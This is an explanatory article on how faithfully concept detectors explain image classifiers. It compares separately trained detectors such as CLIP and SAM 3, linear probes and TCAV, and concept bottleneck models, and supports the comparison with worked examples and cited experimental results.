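# Shared and independent concept detectors: how faithfully they explain a classifier

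## Concepts, detectors and the meaning of faithfulness

A concept-based explanation accounts for a classifier's output in terms of features that people can name. If a program labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might be that the image scored high on "striped" and that a high score on "striped" counts towards "zebra". A concept detector is the function that produces this score. It takes in the image, or something the classifier has computed from the image, and returns a number for how strongly the concept is present. Engineers can build the detector as a separate network, attach it to the classifier's existing layers, or train it together with the classifier. A detector that shares layers with the classifier may be a better guide to how the classifier reaches its output than one built separately, depending on what the two share and what the explanation is supposed to establish.

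### Inside a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, most of them for images. A network is made of layers of units (neurons). Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary from image to image. The last layer returns one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label.

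An analyst can cut the network at any layer into g, the part up to and including that layer, and f, the rest. For an image x, g(x) is the list of activations at the cut, and f(g(x)) is the list of logits. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) uses this notation; some other papers swap the letters. The only input to f is g(x), so a concept that leaves no trace in g(x) cannot affect the label. A concept that does leave a trace may still have no effect, because f may ignore much of what g(x) contains, and this causes most of the problems with concept detectors.

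### Concepts and their detectors

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that maps each input to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is present to some degree. Nobody can write down this function for a concept like "striped", so researchers specify the concept with labelled examples or a text description.

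Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learned concept detectors from example images. To detect stripes, they gathered photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs; for some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough. They ran both sets through a trained image classifier, whose weights stayed fixed, recorded the activations at one layer, and fitted a linear function to separate the two sets. The resulting detector classifies a new image x by whether a weighted sum of its activations g(x) exceeds a threshold. To explain the classifier's predictions, Kim and colleagues then computed whether moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. In the two widely used networks they examined, stripes mattered for zebras and red mattered for fire engines, as expected.

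A concept-based explanation has two parts, a score for the concept and a link from the concept to the class, and some definitions of a concept combine the two. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) quotes Poeta and colleagues, who define concepts as human-interpretable features that are "important for the model's decision-making process". This definition counts a feature as a concept only if the classifier uses it, which is what an explanation has to show. By default, the survey uses a weaker definition, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". The weaker definition is safer here because it leaves open whether the classifier uses the concept.

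### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system with an added component that writes reasons for each decision and was trained on reasons written by people. The component will produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the decision. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's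 actual grounds.

Asking people is therefore the wrong test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness to the user as a third quality, separate from the other two.

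Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human-provided labels as a measure of faithfulness, but concept detectors are usually scored on their accuracy against such labels. A detector that finds stripes perfectly would score perfectly even if the classifier it is meant to explain identified zebras by the savanna behind them.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies and will go wrong on some inputs, so evaluations should measure how faithful it is and on which inputs. They hold that a model described by its makers as "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other. One way to measure faithfulness is to fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the classifier's output from the explanation alone.

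### Four claims in one sentence

A reader may take the sentence "the classifier labelled this bird a curlew because its beak is curved" to mean four different things.

A concept is in an image if the image shows it, such as a curved beak in a photograph of a bird. Anyone can check this by looking at the photograph, without learning anything about how the classifier works.

**The concept is encoded in the classifier.** This means that some function can recover "curved beak" from the activations g(x). Researchers test this by training such a function, called a readout or probe, and measuring its accuracy on new images. A concept can be clearly visible in the image and still fail the test. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) gives the example of a network that guesses people's jobs from photographs. Shoe colour is irrelevant to the task, so the network is likely to discard it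 after the first few layers.

**The concept is used in the decision.** Changing "curved beak" in the activations would change the output. Encoding a concept in a layer does not guarantee that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately from the original model, so its accuracy reflects the information in the layer, regardless of what the model does with it afterwards. Similarly, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

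*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of the gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. A very small network adds three whole numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j from the first unit and k from the third without error, yet overwriting both units with any numbers would leave the output unchanged. The output still depends on k, but only through the middle unit. So a claim that a network uses a concept is always about the concept at a particular place in the network.

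The same thing happens in working classifiers. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope lens in view, so it could not learn to rely on the lens. They then inserted a synthetic lens artefact into the images they used to examine it. The model's early layers encoded the artefact because it was in the images, but the trace faded out about four layers before the output. In a second model, trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma images, the trace persisted up to the logits. Linear probes barely distinguished the two models. When the researchers made the lens more common among the melanoma images in the test data, without changing the first model, the probe's importance score for the lens in that model rose to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*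 (2025) concludes that probes should only suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by other means such as interventions.

One sense of faithfulness is that a concept score measures the concept it is named after. A score labelled "curved beak" may instead respond to something that merely occurs with curved beaks in the training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment in which the layer under study contained only the feature needed for the main task, not the concept. When concept and task were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no concept. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, so a reader of the results would have wrongly concluded that the layer encoded the concept.

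Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how a misnamed concept score affects a model that computes its label from such scores. Suppose the "curved beak" score really tracks cues to the species as a whole. The later part of the model then relies heavily on the score, but as evidence about species. If a birdwatcher looks at the beak and corrects the score, the model treats the correction as evidence about species too, so the effect on the label no longer reflects the birdwatcher's judgement.

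None of the four involves a claim about causes in the world. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. A model may use swelling to grade the arthritis, and an explanation that reports this is faithful even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

### What a detector can share with a classifier

"Sharing", like "explains", can mean several things. Two networks can share an architecture, with the same kinds of layers in the same order, but no weights. They can start from the same weights and diverge during training. A detector can read the classifier's frozen layers, so that it receives the same activations that f receives. The detector and classifier can both depend on layers trained for both tasks at once. Or the classifier can compute its label from the concept scores.

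A detector can be partly shared with the classifier and partly separate from it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili cut a trained classifier at a layer, freeze everything below the cut, copy everything above it, and retrain the copy to detect a concept. Their detector shares the classifier's architecture and lower layers and starts from its weights, but plays no part in its decision. Even separate networks may have a common starting point, because engineers often begin with the same public network, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Here, a detector counts as separate if it was built without weights or activations from the classifier being explained.

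Five arrangements cover most of the literature.

| Arrangement | Architecture | Starting weights | Frozen layers of the classifier | Layers trained for concepts and classes together | Concept scores in the path to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | may match | own | none | none | no |
| Readout (probe) | own, often a single linear function | own | all layers up to the cut | none | no |
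| Fine-tuned copy | same | the classifier's | sometimes the lower ones | none | no |
| Parallel head | one network with two outputs | common to both | none | all layers below the two outputs | no |
| Concept bottleneck | one network, concepts first | common or separate | none | only if both halves train jointly | yes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, since each describes a single network that outputs both concepts and a class. In a parallel head, the concept output and the class output branch off from the same layers. Koh and colleagues note that editing a concept score in such a model does not change the class prediction, because neither branch feeds into the other. In a bottleneck, g(x) is the list of concept scores, and f takes no other input. If a radiologist changes the score for "bone spur", f receives the new value, and the predicted severity of the arthritis can change.

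A concept detector can be in the path to the label without being trained jointly with the classifier. Koh and colleagues also build an "independent" bottleneck, in which g learns to predict concepts from images and f learns to predict classes from the true concept labels. The two are connected only when the model is used, and f then predicts the label from g's scores, although no layer was trained for both tasks.

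The columns differ in which of the four claims they can support. A separate detector can show at most that the concept is in the image. A good readout also shows that the classifier encodes the concept, or something correlated with it. Only the design in the last column makes the label depend on the concept scores. Even there, f may give a particular concept no weight, and the concept's score may respond to the wrong feature.

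### The bird dataset

Many of the experiments use CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that Wah, Branson and colleagues released in 2011 and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected its 11,788 images of 200 species, about 60 for most species, from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to filter them. The workers also marked each image for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of some part of the bird, and 15 are for belly colour. The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a score with "beak" in its name depends on the beak.

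Few concept models use all 312 attributes. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote. Most later work does the same. Every image of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even when a branch hides the part in question, which affects what the accuracy figures mean.

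Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on birds from the test set. The bird models of Koh and colleagues start from such a network. The overlap could inflate all the accuracy figures, though it should matter less when comparing two designs that start from the same pretrained weights.

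## Detectors trained separately from the classifier

A separately trained detector uses nothing from the classifier, so the only way to link a concept to the classifier's output is to run both on the same images and compare the results.

### The procedure

The analyst chooses the concepts and obtains a detector for each. One option is to train a network on images labelled for the concept. Another is to use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which needs only a description in words. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). For an image I and a phrase T such as "a curved beak", Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the concept score as

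S(I, T) = ⟨M_img(I), M_text(T)⟩

where M_img and M_text are the two encoders and the brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. OpenAI trained CLIP to give high scores to images paired with their own captions. Nobody has to label images for the concept, as *CLIP-QDA* (2023) notes, and adding a concept means writing another phrase.

The analyst then runs the detectors and the classifier on the same images and records the results in a table, with one row per image, one column per concept score and a last column for the classifier's prediction. The predictions include the classifier's mistakes, since the analyst wants to explain what the classifier actually outputs.

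The last step is to fit a surrogate that predicts this column from the others. *InterVLS* (2023) uses a linear function of CLIP-based concepts and treats each weight as that concept's influence. A decision tree gives rules instead, such as "if striped and hoofed, then zebra". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes related methods that derive logical formulas from concept scores and predicted labels. The crudest method is to count how often each concept occurs among the images that the classifier labels "zebra".

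A rule from a surrogate tree can look identical to a rule that a classifier follows. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, distinguishes the two by their source. The surrogate's rule summarises another model's inputs and outputs, whereas a rule list that makes the predictions itself shows the rule it used.

CLIP scores can also be the only input to a new classifier, as in *CLIP-QDA*, which makes the classifier a concept bottleneck. Much of the evidence on CLIP's reliability comes from research on concept bottlenecks, but it applies here because the concept scores are computed in the same way.

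### The case for independence

Suppose a health authority wants to compare five classifiers that grade photographs of the retina. If it uses a single lesion detector, each photograph gets the same lesion score whichever classifier is being explained, so any difference between the explanations must come from the classifiers' outputs. If it instead trains a separate detector on each classifier's activations, "lesion" could mean something slightly different for each classifier.

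Training a detector separately also keeps the classifier's mistakes out of it. If a classifier's layers cannot distinguish a haemorrhage from a smudge on the lens, a detector that uses those layers cannot either. A separate detector trained on good labels can tell the two apart, so the authority learns that the classifier grades smudged photographs as diseased.

The most practical argument for separately trained detectors is that they don't require access to the classifier's internals. *OCCAM* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, assumes that the analyst can submit any image and see the output scores, but cannot see weights, gradients or activations. Many commercial systems offer no more than this. A surrogate model that uses concept scores from separate detectors works under these conditions and needs only one query per image. Methods that submit many altered versions of each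 image may run into limits. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) had to leave Google's Gemini out of a test of concept detectors because submitting many modified retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's restrictions.

These are good reasons to trust a separate detector's description of the image, but they do not apply to the surrogate, which is the source of the claim about the classifier.

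### Wolves, huskies and snow

A hypothetical classifier separates wolves from huskies by their ears alone and is right on 95% of the images of each animal. Half of the images show wolves. Snow appears in 90% of the wolf images and 10% of the husky images, and within each animal it is unrelated to the classifier's errors. An analyst who suspects that the classifier relies on snow runs a perfect snow detector on the same images.

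On a wolf image, snow and the classifier's output agree if there is snow and the classifier outputs "wolf", with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. They also agree if there is no snow and the classifier wrongly outputs "husky", with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The sum is 0.86, and the calculation for husky images gives the same result. Snow therefore agrees with the classifier on 86% of images, although it plays no part in any decision. In a logistic regression, which models the odds of each output, snow would multiply the odds of "wolf" by about 38.

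Even with more images, the surrogate would not show whether the classifier uses snow. A second classifier that uses only snow, but misreads it at random on 14% of images, would also output "wolf" for 86% of the snowy images and 14% of the others. It would therefore produce the same surrogate as the first classifier, which ignores snow.

The true labels do distinguish the two classifiers. Among wolves, the first classifier is right 95% of the time with or without snow, while the second is right on 86% of the wolves in snow and only 14% of the rest. An analyst should therefore always make the comparison within each class. Here, that comparison shows which classifier uses snow only because the example assumes that nothing else varies with snow. In real photographs, wolves in snow might also have thicker coats or stand further from the camera, and either could affect the classifier's output.

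If an ear detector is added to the surrogate and detects the classifier's cue without error, snow has nothing left to explain. But if the detector misreads the cue at random on one image in ten, snow still appears to matter. Among the images the detector scores as wolf-eared, the classifier outputs "wolf" for 98% of those with snow and 59% of those without, and the odds of "wolf" are 38 times as high with snow. A long list of concepts therefore protects the analyst only if it includes the real cue and the detector for that cue is close to perfect. Comparing the two networks' gradients, or editing the snow out of the photographs, gives firmer evidence because both methods examine how the classifier responds to a change.

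In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates of this kind on real classifiers. They trained three image classifiers on celebrity faces and three on everyday scenes. As a reference, they blacked out the part of the image showing a concept and recorded how much the class probability fell. They then fitted surrogates on concept scores from CLIP and from SigLIP, a similar model, and compared the surrogates' weights with the reference. The rank correlation was between 0.14 and 0.29 for faces and between 0.16 and 0.21 for scenes, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

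Those correlations are weak, but the method of Kim and colleagues, which uses the classifier's own activations, did little better on faces (0.19 to 0.32) and worse on scenes (0.03 to 0.12). Access to the classifier's layers therefore did not guarantee a better explanation. The reference is also imperfect, because a black patch is itself an unusual input for a classifier.

### Detail that the classifier has lost

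A separate detector may also pick up features that the classifier could not have used. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names, takes images at 1008 × 1008 pixels. Many classifiers shrink their images to 224 × 224, about a twentieth as many pixels. A thin ring around a bird's eye might be visible at the larger size but lost at the smaller one. If only one species in the data has the ring, the detector's score for the ring will still predict when the classifier names that species, even though the classifier recognises it by other markings.

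Information can also disappear inside the classifier. In one of the two skin-cancer classifiers of Rane and colleagues, the trace of the microscope lens disappeared this way. A separately trained lens detector would give the same scores for both, because its scores depend only on the photographs.

### How reliable the available detectors are

Unlike the perfect snow detector in the example, real detectors make errors, and CLIP's errors tend to depend on the image's class. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this with concepts closely tied to one class. On the CUB bird photographs, the average CLIP score was 15.58 for images of the class with the concept visible, 15.61 for images of the same class without it, and 12.73 for images of another class that never has it. The score fell when the bird belonged to another class, but not when the part was missing. In half of the comparisons within a class,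 the images without the part scored higher on average. That rate was 40% for both architectural styles and ImageNet objects.

A concept score that tracks the class is worse for a surrogate than one with random errors. Random errors weaken the score's correlation with the classifier's output, but a score that tracks the class will correlate with the output of any accurate classifier, whatever features that classifier uses. Tokas and colleagues describe a related fault in which vision-language models can give "baldness" and "male" similar vectors. A surrogate for a gender classifier might then give baldness a large weight even if the classifier ignored hair.

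In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of three models with existing concept labels. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes; and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The table gives precision (how often the model's answers were right) and then recall (how many of the true values it found), averaged over concepts.

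| Detector | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are for the simplest pictures, plain coloured solids in an empty room. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included few such images, since the models could surely recognise the colours and shapes in other pictures. Grounding DINO's bird scores look excellent, but if all birds of a species share the same labels for the 112 concepts, as is usual, a detector could score well by recognising the species. Debole and colleagues also expected larger models to do better but need more computing power, so these figures describe the small models that concept researchers typically use.

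Training on a few hundred labelled images can produce better concept detectors than text prompts do. In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) kept CLIP's image encoder but replaced the prompts with a statistical model fitted to 340 images with concept labels. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1. A method that uses CLIP's text similarities directly scored 0.56 on the birds and 0.42 on skin lesions, while theirs scored 0.82 and 0.67. Even an ordinary concept network trained on the same number of labelled images beat the text similarities on all four of their datasets. So the weakness lies largely in how a phrase is turned into a score, and training on labelled images is the better option when an analyst can get the labels.

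The same experiments show that a surrogate can fit well even when its concept scores are inaccurate. One bottleneck trained to match CLIP's similarities predicted celebrities' gender with an F1 of 0.99, but its average F1 on the concepts was 0.58.

A detector's reliability also depends on the type of concept. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP matched words to the right object best for colour, then for shape and material, and worst for size and position, so an explanation that uses "red" deserves more trust than one that uses "large".

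Segmentation models mark where a concept appears, so an analyst can check a score against the image. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 207,000 concepts and a model that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every instance of it. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, ran the model on images that all contained the requested concept. The median share of images with at least one detection was 99% for names of things and 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors. It was 2% for concepts that depend on the rest of the scene, such as "camouflaged object", and zero for edges and skeletons.

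The wording of the prompt alone could decide the result. On one set of images, SAM 3 detected "glass" in 93% and "see-through object" in 1%. An analyst who had chosen the second phrase would have concluded that transparency had almost nothing to do with the classifier's output. Wu and colleagues traced the failures to a score for whether the concept is present anywhere in the image, which multiplies the score of every detection. When they set this presence score to 1 for "camouflaged object", the overlap between SAM 3's outlines and the true ones rose from 0.01 to 0.47 on one test set. SAM 3 had located many of the objects, but the low presence score had suppressed the detections. Fixing the score at 1 does not work in general, because SAM 3 can then no longer indicate that a concept is absent.

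*From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested segmentation models on 2,146 pairs of correct and misleading phrases for edited images. The models often outlined an object that the phrase did not accurately describe. SAM 3's presence score prevented some of these errors but not all.

### The ConceptSMILE audit

Mollapour and colleagues offer a way to check a detector before relying on it. They tested two detectors on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One detector was MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about the three concepts. They divided each photograph into about seven regions, made 50 versions with different regions blacked out, and recorded how each concept score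 changed.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much the masking affected a concept's evidence and how much the detector's score for that concept changed. For vessels, Qwen2.5-VL scored between 0.58 and 0.71, and the correlation was statistically significant in all four collections. For lesions, it scored between 0.18 and 0.45, which was not significant in any collection. MedSAM did better on lesions, scoring between 0.41 and 0.62, but the correlation was significant in only two collections. Its vessel scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.50, and none were significant.

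The audit also tested whether irrelevant marks disturbed the detectors. After the researchers added a hospital logo to the photographs, the regions that mattered for MedSAM's vessel score overlapped with the original ones by only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means no change. Some of the paper's other figures are less usable because, for two of the collections, many of the scores for how accurately Qwen2.5-VL's explanations pointed to the right regions match, to four decimals, scores given elsewhere for how well a surrogate fitted the model's responses.

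These faithfulness scores all concern the detector pathway, and the experiment included no separate classifier for the concepts to explain. A correlation of 0.71 for vessels means that Qwen2.5-VL's answer about vessels depended on the parts of the photograph that show them. It is not evidence that a program grading diabetic eye disease uses vessels. An analyst who paired the audited detector with such a program would still face the problem of the wolves in the snow.

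## Detectors that read the classifier's frozen layers

A readout receives the same activations as the classifier's remaining layers, so an analyst can calculate how the label would change if those activations moved in the direction of a concept. A separate detector does not allow this calculation.

### The linear readout

Kim and colleagues fitted their readout for "striped" to the activations g(x) at one layer of the classifier. If the layer has m units, each image becomes a list of m numbers, or a point in a space with m dimensions. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and adds up the results:

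score(x) = w · g(x) + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training sets w and b so that the score is positive for striped images and negative for the others.

The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector w is perpendicular ("normal") to this boundary, so the score rises fastest in the direction of w. Dividing w by its length gives a vector v of length 1, the concept activation vector.

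Kim and colleagues found that readouts for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and other complex concepts were more accurate in the higher layers.

A simple readout's success is better evidence that the classifier can use a concept, because a large nonlinear readout might work out the concept from activations that the classifier's later layers could not combine in that way. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares a simple readout to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the success of someone cleverer would prove much less. However, when a linear readout fails, the concept may still be there in a more complicated form.

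### From the vector to a TCAV score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, uses the vector to link a concept to a class. Let f_k be the part of the classifier that turns the activations into the logit for class k. Its gradient, ∇f_k, lists how fast the logit rises as each activation increases. The sensitivity of class k to the concept on image x is the derivative of the logit along v:

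S(x) = ∇f_k(g(x)) · v

A positive value means that a very small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. The analyst calculates S(x) for every image of the class and counts how often it is positive:

TCAV score = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the derivative's size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets 1, while one with a large positive effect on only half of them gets 0.5.

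Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the vector, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They kept the concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. The test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

They also checked TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out which cue a network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions, where it would stay accurate only if it used the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture the higher score. For cucumbers, the reliance varied between networks, and the TCAV scores followed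 it closely. Fifty people who tried to answer the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most, were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that TCAV can work. It may have worked here partly because of how Kim and colleagues made the concept examples. For the caption vectors, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption in each image, so the vectors could not pick up anything from the picture. When analysts collect ordinary photographs of a concept, the vectors can also pick up other things in the photographs.

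### Stripes and grass

Suppose a layer has two units, one for stripes and one for grass, and the zebra logit is 3 × stripes. The logit's gradient is then (3, 0) for every image. Its derivative is 3 along the true stripes direction, (1, 0), and 0 along the true grass direction, (0, 1), because the logit doesn't depend on grass.

An analyst collects photographs of grass, many of which happen to show zebras, and a set of random photographs with little of either. On average, the grass photographs are 0.6 higher on the stripes unit and 0.8 higher on the grass unit. If the two activations vary equally and independently within each set, the best linear boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two averages. The fitted vector is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The derivative of the zebra logit along it is

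3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8

so grass looks important. The derivative is 1.8 for every zebra photograph, which gives grass a TCAV score of 1, the same as stripes. The significance test does not catch the mistake, since a new random set leaves the zebras in the grass photographs and every refit gives much the same vector. A slight mixture is enough to cause the problem. With a fitted vector of (0.1, 0.995), the derivative is only 0.3, but the TCAV score is still 1.

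*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled and notes that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other without the analyst knowing. An example from Kim and colleagues suggests how easily vectors become entangled. When they used a vector fitted for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits and ties.

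A partial remedy is to take all the examples from one class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends. If the analyst compares zebras on grass with zebras on bare earth, both sets have stripes, so the fitted vector is close to (0, 1) and the derivative is close to 0. This requires enough zebras without grass, and it fails if the zebras on grass differ in some other way that the classifier uses.

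The skin-cancer experiments of Rane and colleagues include a real counterpart to the grass. They took a classifier that had learned to use a microscope lens as a shortcut and tested it on images to which they had added a printed timestamp. No training image had contained a timestamp, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on one. When they put the timestamps mostly on images with the lens, the linear readout's importance score for "timestamp" rose with the correlation between timestamp and lens. The scores from concept activation vectors ranged from 0.5% to 11% of the total across test sets. A variant designed to be less sensitive to unrelated variation in the activations stayed at about 9%.

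They also ran simulations in which they knew how much each concept contributed to a layer's activations. As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear readout's importance scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and credits shared variation to the strongest contributor. Its scores for these concepts grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. In the layer before the logit, ICON's total error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is completely wrong. ICON is clearly better, but an error of 0.22 is not small, and it can credit the right concept only if the analyst has listed it.

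### Concepts without a straight boundary

A classifier's activations need not be arranged so that a flat boundary separates images with a concept from those without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The activations for the four species could lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line could then separate any one species from the rest, but not the two striped species from the other two.

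Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Their readout classifies a new image by how close its activations are to those of the positive and negative examples, so a concept can occupy several separate clusters. The curved readout was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in the later layers. They also replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region.

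They then compared both scores with the share of each class's images that show the concept according to human labels. On the CUB bird photographs, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. On handwritten digits it was 1.00 and 0.60, and on heartbeat recordings 0.99 and 0.74. They conclude that TCAR is more faithful to the true association between classes and concepts.

That conclusion is about how often a concept is present, which is what TCAR counts. TCAV is supposed to measure how the output responds to the concept, so the human labels are the wrong standard for it. If nine in ten zebras in the data stand on grass, an accurate region gives grass a TCAR score of 0.9, even for the classifier above, whose zebra logit ignores grass. The curved boundary makes for a better detector, but without a derivative the score no longer says anything about use. (Concept Gradient, which fine-tunes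 a copy of the classifier, keeps a derivative without needing a flat boundary.)

### Encoded but not used

Neural networks carry a great deal of information that their later layers do not use, because training rewards correct labels and does not penalise unused information. Yetman points out that a street map of Toronto similarly carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, which people do not use to navigate.

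Suppose the last layer before the logits has 2,048 units, as in the standard image classifier ResNet50, and there are only two classes. The label depends on which logit is larger, and the difference between the logits is a single weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The activations can therefore vary in 2,047 independent directions without changing the label, and a detector that reads this layer can use any of them.

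A network does not have to learn to carry this information. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each layer's input a linear function could reconstruct from the layer's output, then repeated the test after giving the layer random weights. In 10 of 13 trained image classifiers, the random weights preserved more of the input on average than the trained ones, though several of the differences were tiny. They reconstructed layer inputs rather than named concepts, but the result suggests that an accurate readout is weak evidence of learning without a comparison to the same readout on an untrained network.

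A medical example from Crabbé and van der Schaar needs that comparison. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that readouts could identify each patient's tumour grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. They took this as strong evidence that the network had learned the grading system on its own. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so a network that only passed those scores along might produce the same result.

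Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested directly whether a readout's accuracy depends on the network needing the information. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained one network on a control set of only those training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose between the answers. They trained another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze both networks and trained readouts to tell past from present tense in new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

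The table gives the readouts' accuracy in percent for one of their four architectures. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training, pretrained word vectors | Control training, pretrained word vectors | Ordinary training, random word vectors | Control training, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
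| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The readout performed almost as well on the control network, which had no use for the property. With pretrained word vectors, the largest drop across all four architectures and three properties was 2.6 percentage points, and in two cases the readout did slightly better on the control network.

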